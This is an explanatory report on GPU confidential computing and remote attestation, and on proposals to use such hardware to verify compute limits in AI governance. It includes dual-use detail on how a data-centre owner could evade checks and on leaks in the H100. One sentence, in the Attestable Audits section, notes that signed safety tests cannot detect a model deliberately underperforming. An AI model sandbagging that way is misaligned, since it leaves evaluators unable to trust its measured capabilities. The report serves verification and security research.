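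Intel says customers would normally need two attestation services, one for the processor and one for the GPU, but can use its Intel Trust Authority for both. Intel's *GPU attestation* explains that the service checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and returns one token with both sets of claims. NVIDIA still decides whether the GPU passes. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel also offers attestation of the GPU alone but doesn't consider it a complete solution.

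Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, reuses the TPM's registers instead. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that runs inside the confidential virtual machine and that AMD's security processor attests. After the driver fetches the GPU's report, other software can extend the GPU's measurements into the virtual TPM's registers. The company then receives evidence about both chips in a form that existing TPM verifiers can largely process.

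The company has to rely on the measured software in the virtual machine to connect the two sets of evidence. That software acts as the lead attester and reports on the GPU with which it shares a session. CENSUS tested Intel TDX with H100s on early-access Google Cloud servers in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, and the core attestation steps for both chips worked as expected.

Some of the GPU's measurements can change after boot, and software in the virtual machine can request a new report at any time. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends repeating attestation occasionally while the workload runs.

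### What outsiders could still see on the H100

NVIDIA publishes little about how confidential-computing mode works, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, worked out the details for a paper at the 2026 MLSys conference. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. NVIDIA's kernel drivers are open source, so the researchers added code to record what passed between the drivers and the GPU. For closed-source parts, they substituted modified libraries and observed the calls that went through them.

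They first tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, which the host normally uses to configure the chip. A program read the whole 16-megabyte register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA hasn't published what most of them do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining exposure was harmful and asked NVIDIA to explain it.

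They then examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. After start-up, the jobs that manage shared memory had the best protection, with their instructions, queues and completion signals all encrypted or inside protected memory. The GPU and driver also encrypted the contents of management commands, memory transfers and error reports.

Metadata leaked from several of these paths. The headers of management commands were readable, so an operator could follow the driver's activity and perhaps make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands by changing unprotected queue positions. The duration of a memory transfer hinted at its size. The driver signed its instructions to erase GPU memory but didn't encrypt them, and the signal that an erasure had finished was unprotected.

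The researchers didn't report recovering a model or user data through any of these leaks. But model weights and user data pass through closed-source CUDA software, and the researchers rated the security of that path as unknown. They could see that the software obtained encryption keys but had to infer how it used them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, which may have changed the drivers since the tests.

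### What Blackwell changes

A large model often needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described encrypted copying between H100s. The mode that NVIDIA later released for eight Hopper GPUs encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU but leaves NVLink unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues say was for performance reasons. Someone who tapped the NVLink connections could therefore read the data. Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink, and one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight Blackwell GPUs.

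Blackwell seems to handle the GPU's own memory as Hopper does. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same process for both generations, in which the GPU decrypts data as it enters protected memory and then works on it. The data's protection then depends on the firewalls and on how hard it is to reach memory inside the chip's package. NVIDIA says confidential computing mode isn't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Asad and Grunseid describe model weights as encrypted in the B200's memory, but they didn't test this.

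Blackwell hardware can also work without bounce buffers. TDISP, a protocol for admitting a device to a virtual machine's protected area, lets the GPU read and write that machine's protected memory directly. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the connection in hardware. The processor and software must support both standards, and any switch between the processor and GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through. Linux gained its first support for the link encryption and device authentication only in version 6.19, in February 2026. The B200 system that Asad and Grunseid measured that June still used bounce buffers.

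NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the single-GPU mode with bounce buffers as generally available on the B200, but without key rotation (replacing session keys during use).

### What the protection costs on a B200

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s. They ran each workload there twice with the same disks, model files and GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential-computing setting and whether Intel TDX protected the virtual machine. The results therefore give the combined slowdown from both.

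| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |
| Serving with poor configurations | 30 to 40% |

With protection on, the GPUs computed as fast as before, but communication took longer. Starting one small program on the GPU, which AI software may do hundreds of times for each word it generates, took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 such starts per step, each step took 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as a single job, the slowdown fell to 4%. The measured increase in start time accounts for only about 60% of the extra time when the programs were started separately, so other communication must have contributed too.

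Encrypted NVLink traffic is harder to avoid. It caused the entire slowdown in training, where GPUs exchange large amounts of data, and it explains why serving the model slowed down less on four GPUs than on eight.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the 30 to 40% penalties to avoidable choices, mainly serving software that lacks the right patches or submits every operation separately. But they also list workloads with long prompts and short answers among the causes, and a company whose customers use its model that way can't remove the penalty by changing its configuration.

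The company sells confidential computing, so it benefits from low figures, but the paired design makes the comparison easy for others to repeat. The study assumed the system was secure and didn't test it. It also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting a confidential virtual machine, which would matter most to customers who rent GPUs for short jobs.

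## Attestation in proposals to verify AI computing (2023 to 2026)

Confidential computing protects a customer from the operator of a rented machine. Several governance proposals would instead use the same hardware to give a regulator or a foreign government reliable evidence about the machine's owner. The signatures work as before, but the owner may now have a motive to cheat. The owner also keeps the machine in its own building and decides which machines anyone else sees.

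A customer can withhold the model's decryption key if the attestation evidence is bad or missing. A government checking someone else's computation, possibly months after it finished, does not have that option, so it needs a record of what happened.

### One claim, taken apart

A data centre's operator might claim that it trained no model with more than 10^25 operations (arithmetic steps), the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If the data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

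The owner's attestation evidence covers the chips, their firmware and the software loaded at launch, but not the number of operations performed afterward. It also covers only the current session, so the owner could train the forbidden model with the protections off, reset the GPUs and then pass every check.

| What the inspector has to establish | Source of evidence | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
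| The GPUs are genuine | GPU certificates | Yes |
| They run known firmware | GPU attestation reports | Yes |
| Known software was loaded | Processor evidence | Yes |
| Each training run used the stated number of operations | A truthful record of the workload | Only in limited prototypes |
| Nothing ran outside the record | Logging that the owner can't switch off, or outside monitoring | No |
| The owner left no chips out | Chip registries, inspections, intelligence | Partly |

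The record has to connect one run with the next. Suppose the owner trains a model for 6 × 10^24 operations, saves it, and a month later continues from the saved copy for another 6 × 10^24. Each run is under the limit, but the finished model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

Undeclared chips are an even harder problem. If the owner declares 9,000 GPUs and keeps the other 1,000 elsewhere, the hidden GPUs can reach 10^25 operations in about 290 days while all 9,000 declared GPUs produce accurate attestations.

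### Four subgoals and a signed record of the work

The most detailed treatment of this problem is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025. It deals with computations that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. Owners would first declare their large clusters and what they used them for, through technology that keeps the details confidential. The inspecting side would then have four subgoals:

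1. Check that the owner really did the declared training or other work.
2. Check that this work complies with the rules.
3. Check that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Check that there are no undeclared clusters.

In the example, the inspector confirms the declared training runs, adds up their operations, looks for unrecorded runs on the 10,000 GPUs, and looks for additional GPUs. The owner needs to defeat only one of these checks. If three of them would each catch cheating 95% of the time and the fourth only 30%, a rational owner would target the fourth, and the scheme would catch cheating about 30% of the time. An owner could also spread a violation over several subgoals, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, such as setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall threshold.

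They would use the chip's own security features mainly for workload certificates. The chip would sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular output came from a particular model and input. If the certificate also included the starting model's hash, an inspector could match the end of the first run above to the start of the second and add the two together. Similar ideas go back at least to 2023, when Shavit proposed firmware that periodically saves snapshots of a model's weights and records their hashes, so that inspectors could later examine the logs of a sample of chips. A limited open-source version of workload certificates also exists.

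A certificate is of little use if the owner can delete it or decline to make it. The design therefore depends on secure boot, set up so that the chip always runs approved firmware, which always writes the certificates. The owner must not be able to turn this off without leaving traces. Confidential computing would help keep the records private, but Baker and colleagues don't treat it as essential.

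Nobody has yet worked out how the firmware should identify what it is recording. A GPU multiplies large blocks of numbers, and an owner who wants to hide a training run can disguise which blocks are model weights and which are data. The paper lists this and the security of the hardware as open research problems.

Certificates could serve the first three subgoals, but they would not help with clusters unknown to the inspector. For those clusters, the paper considers chips that refuse non-compliant work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive signed permission. These chips would enforce the rules as well as verify compliance, so whoever grants permission would gain power over other people's computers. Inspectors would still need another way to find older chips without these restrictions.

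The on-chip features are one of six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Two of the others use separate devices. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips to compare with the declared work. Analog sensors would measure signals such as power use, while trusted computers re-ran random segments of the declared training to check that they gave roughly the claimed results. The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These need no new chips and could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret.

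### Commitments, and a data centre that both sides trust

An inspector who wants to test the actual training data and model runs into the owner's reluctance to reveal them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from July 2025, describe two ways around this. Both use cryptographic commitments, short values such as hashes that fix the contents of a file without revealing them:

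1. While the owner's data centre works, its hardware produces commitments to the code, inputs and outputs, and the inspector receives them.
2. The owner later sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and have inspected.
3. Computers there check the files against the commitments, which exposes any file that the owner has changed.
4. The inspector's tests run on the files, and only the results leave the building.

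The approaches differ in the first step. In one, attested software makes the commitments, using the confidential computing already present in leading AI chips. The other puts special network hardware around groups of chips and commits to all traffic crossing each group's boundary. Doing this for every link would be impractical because chips within a group exchange too much data.

Commitments stop the owner from changing a record after committing to it, but an owner who can corrupt the first step can commit to a false record. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. The two approaches could also run in parallel, with separate roots of trust, so that someone trying to cheat would have to defeat both.

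Harack and colleagues expect that serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years, and that off-chip devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect both the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The months-long estimate looks hard to defend because, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has shown the network approach working at scale. AI systems that use the internet while they work are also a problem for their scheme, since the outside data can carry information in both directions.

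### A prototype that signs test results

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one part of these proposals on a small scale. The system, built at Cambridge, runs a safety test on a secret model and signs the result, without showing the model to the auditor or the auditor's test data to the model's developer.

A TEE starts from a published software image and proves this by attestation. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest of the system. It then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, which goes into a public log. Someone who later uses the model through another TEE can receive a signed statement with each answer, confirming that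 it came from the model with that score.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE, which at the time could use only CPUs. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compressed its weights to four bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge score |
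|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Using the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as doing the same work on CPUs without it. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but by their own figures that is the ratio for CPUs without the enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times the GPU's. Most of the overhead comes from running a language model on CPUs, and they expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce it to as little as five times. Asad and Grunseid's results on B200s suggest it could go lower.

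The UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, in a pilot that used existing confidential computing for secret safety tests. For the example claim, such systems help only with the second subgoal. They can prove how a model scored, but the signed result would be the same whether the model was trained with 10^24 or 10^26 operations. They also can't detect whether a model deliberately underperformed.

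### How close the parts are to use

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms in April on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Some of the ratings bear directly on the example:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Locating chips by software | Near-term |
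| Remote attestation that resists a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Using TEEs to prove what a workload did | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |

The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are among the least ready. GPUs already have counters for operations, but their makers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them.

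The rating for TEEs is based partly on the outdated statement that confidential computing doesn't support work on several GPUs. A single confidential virtual machine can now use eight Blackwell GPUs. This doesn't change the rating much, because a large training run uses thousands of GPUs, and an inspector would have to combine evidence from hundreds of these virtual machines and show that none were left out.

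In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applied the same scale to 20 ways of governing AI models in use. Fifteen use commercial technology already in production. The paper rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. As a small check, a second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

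### Trusting the chip's maker

Attestation of an NVIDIA GPU depends on NVIDIA at nearly every step. A hospital that already buys NVIDIA's chips may be comfortable with this, but a Chinese inspector would have to accept an American company's word about American data centres. An American inspector would face the same difficulty with Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres.

Running a separate verifier helps only a little, because the certificates still lead back to the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could take over the power to approve firmware, and that chipmakers could disclose their designs for comparison with the finished hardware. That comparison would be difficult because, according to Harack and colleagues, any technique for checking the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it, so inspectors could at best examine samples. They consider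 simple off-chip devices more promising, since both sides could design them together and make them in older factories. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on TEEs from several makers and letting each party choose which result to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but a failure in any one TEE would expose the secret model.

A fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in June 2026 that even an honest manufacturer can make mistakes that outsiders can't find, because they can't audit the designs. The exposed H100 registers that Gu and colleagues couldn't explain support this argument. Baker and colleagues add that NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and that chipmakers rarely invite leading security laboratories to attack their products.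 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

Designers could use open-source roots of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which anyone can examine. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and it doesn't repair chips already in use. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but hardware flaws may require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

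### Owners who can open the machine

In October 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys from it. Anyone with such a key can sign false evidence that passes the usual checks. Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope for its confidential-computing products.

That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose. It is much less useful to an inspector, because the party under suspicion controls access to the building. The same problem affects data-centre guidance, such as the draft the Trusted Computing Group published in May 2026, because the owner controls the physical security that keeps strangers away from the servers.

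The usual reply is that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Companies trying to avoid a rule will mostly attack the software, and existing protections can make this expensive. Well-funded groups may also attack individual chips. A state can take chips apart in a specialised laboratory but would struggle to do so thousands of times, so the greater danger is that it plants a flaw in a whole production run. Ansari argues that defences against a state should aim to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification.

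Harack and colleagues describe what this would involve: inspectors present when the hardware is installed, sealed enclosures, cameras and other sensors that can detect tampering without revealing the computations, and random visits afterwards. These measures would make a physical attack much riskier. But they require inspectors in the building, and a large part of attestation's appeal was that it could replace them.

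### Where the chip is

Export controls depend on a GPU's location, which standard attestation doesn't show. A GPU's certificates and firmware measurements stay the same when it is moved abroad, and it can send a fresh report from anywhere with a network connection.

Timing a chip's signed reply to a challenge shows roughly where the chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply four milliseconds after sending the challenge, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 600 kilometres. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method depends on the signing key staying in the chip. Otherwise, a computer near Singapore could answer for a GPU on another continent. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen such servers might cost less than $1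 million over several years.

Another proposal adds evidence from a TPM to tie a workload to a particular data centre. The TPM can't detect its own location either, so a trusted party has to record which TPMs are in which building and notice if one moves. This suits a customer who trusts a cloud company's records and wants to confirm that its work is running in that data centre, but it suits an inspector less well if the owner keeps the records.

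On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence service. The requirement is meant to combat smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA had earlier described it as optional and stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

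Fleet Intelligence does use GPU attestation, but for a different task. A program on the server sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service to be checked, either daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports this check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can join Fleet Intelligence without it.

A GPU's location has to come from something other than attestation. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* has customers assign machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or country, so a zone is a customer's label, not a measurement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system assesses location from server data and communication delays. NVIDIA hasn't published enough detail to show whether the GPU signs the timed replies with its own key. If it doesn't, the delay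 locates only the server's software, and linking that location to a particular GPU depends on trusting that software.

The program runs on a machine the customer controls, and it can't report on a GPU in a server where it isn't installed. A chip that stops reporting may have gone to a smuggler, or it may have broken. NVIDIA still checks shipments in person at customers' sites.
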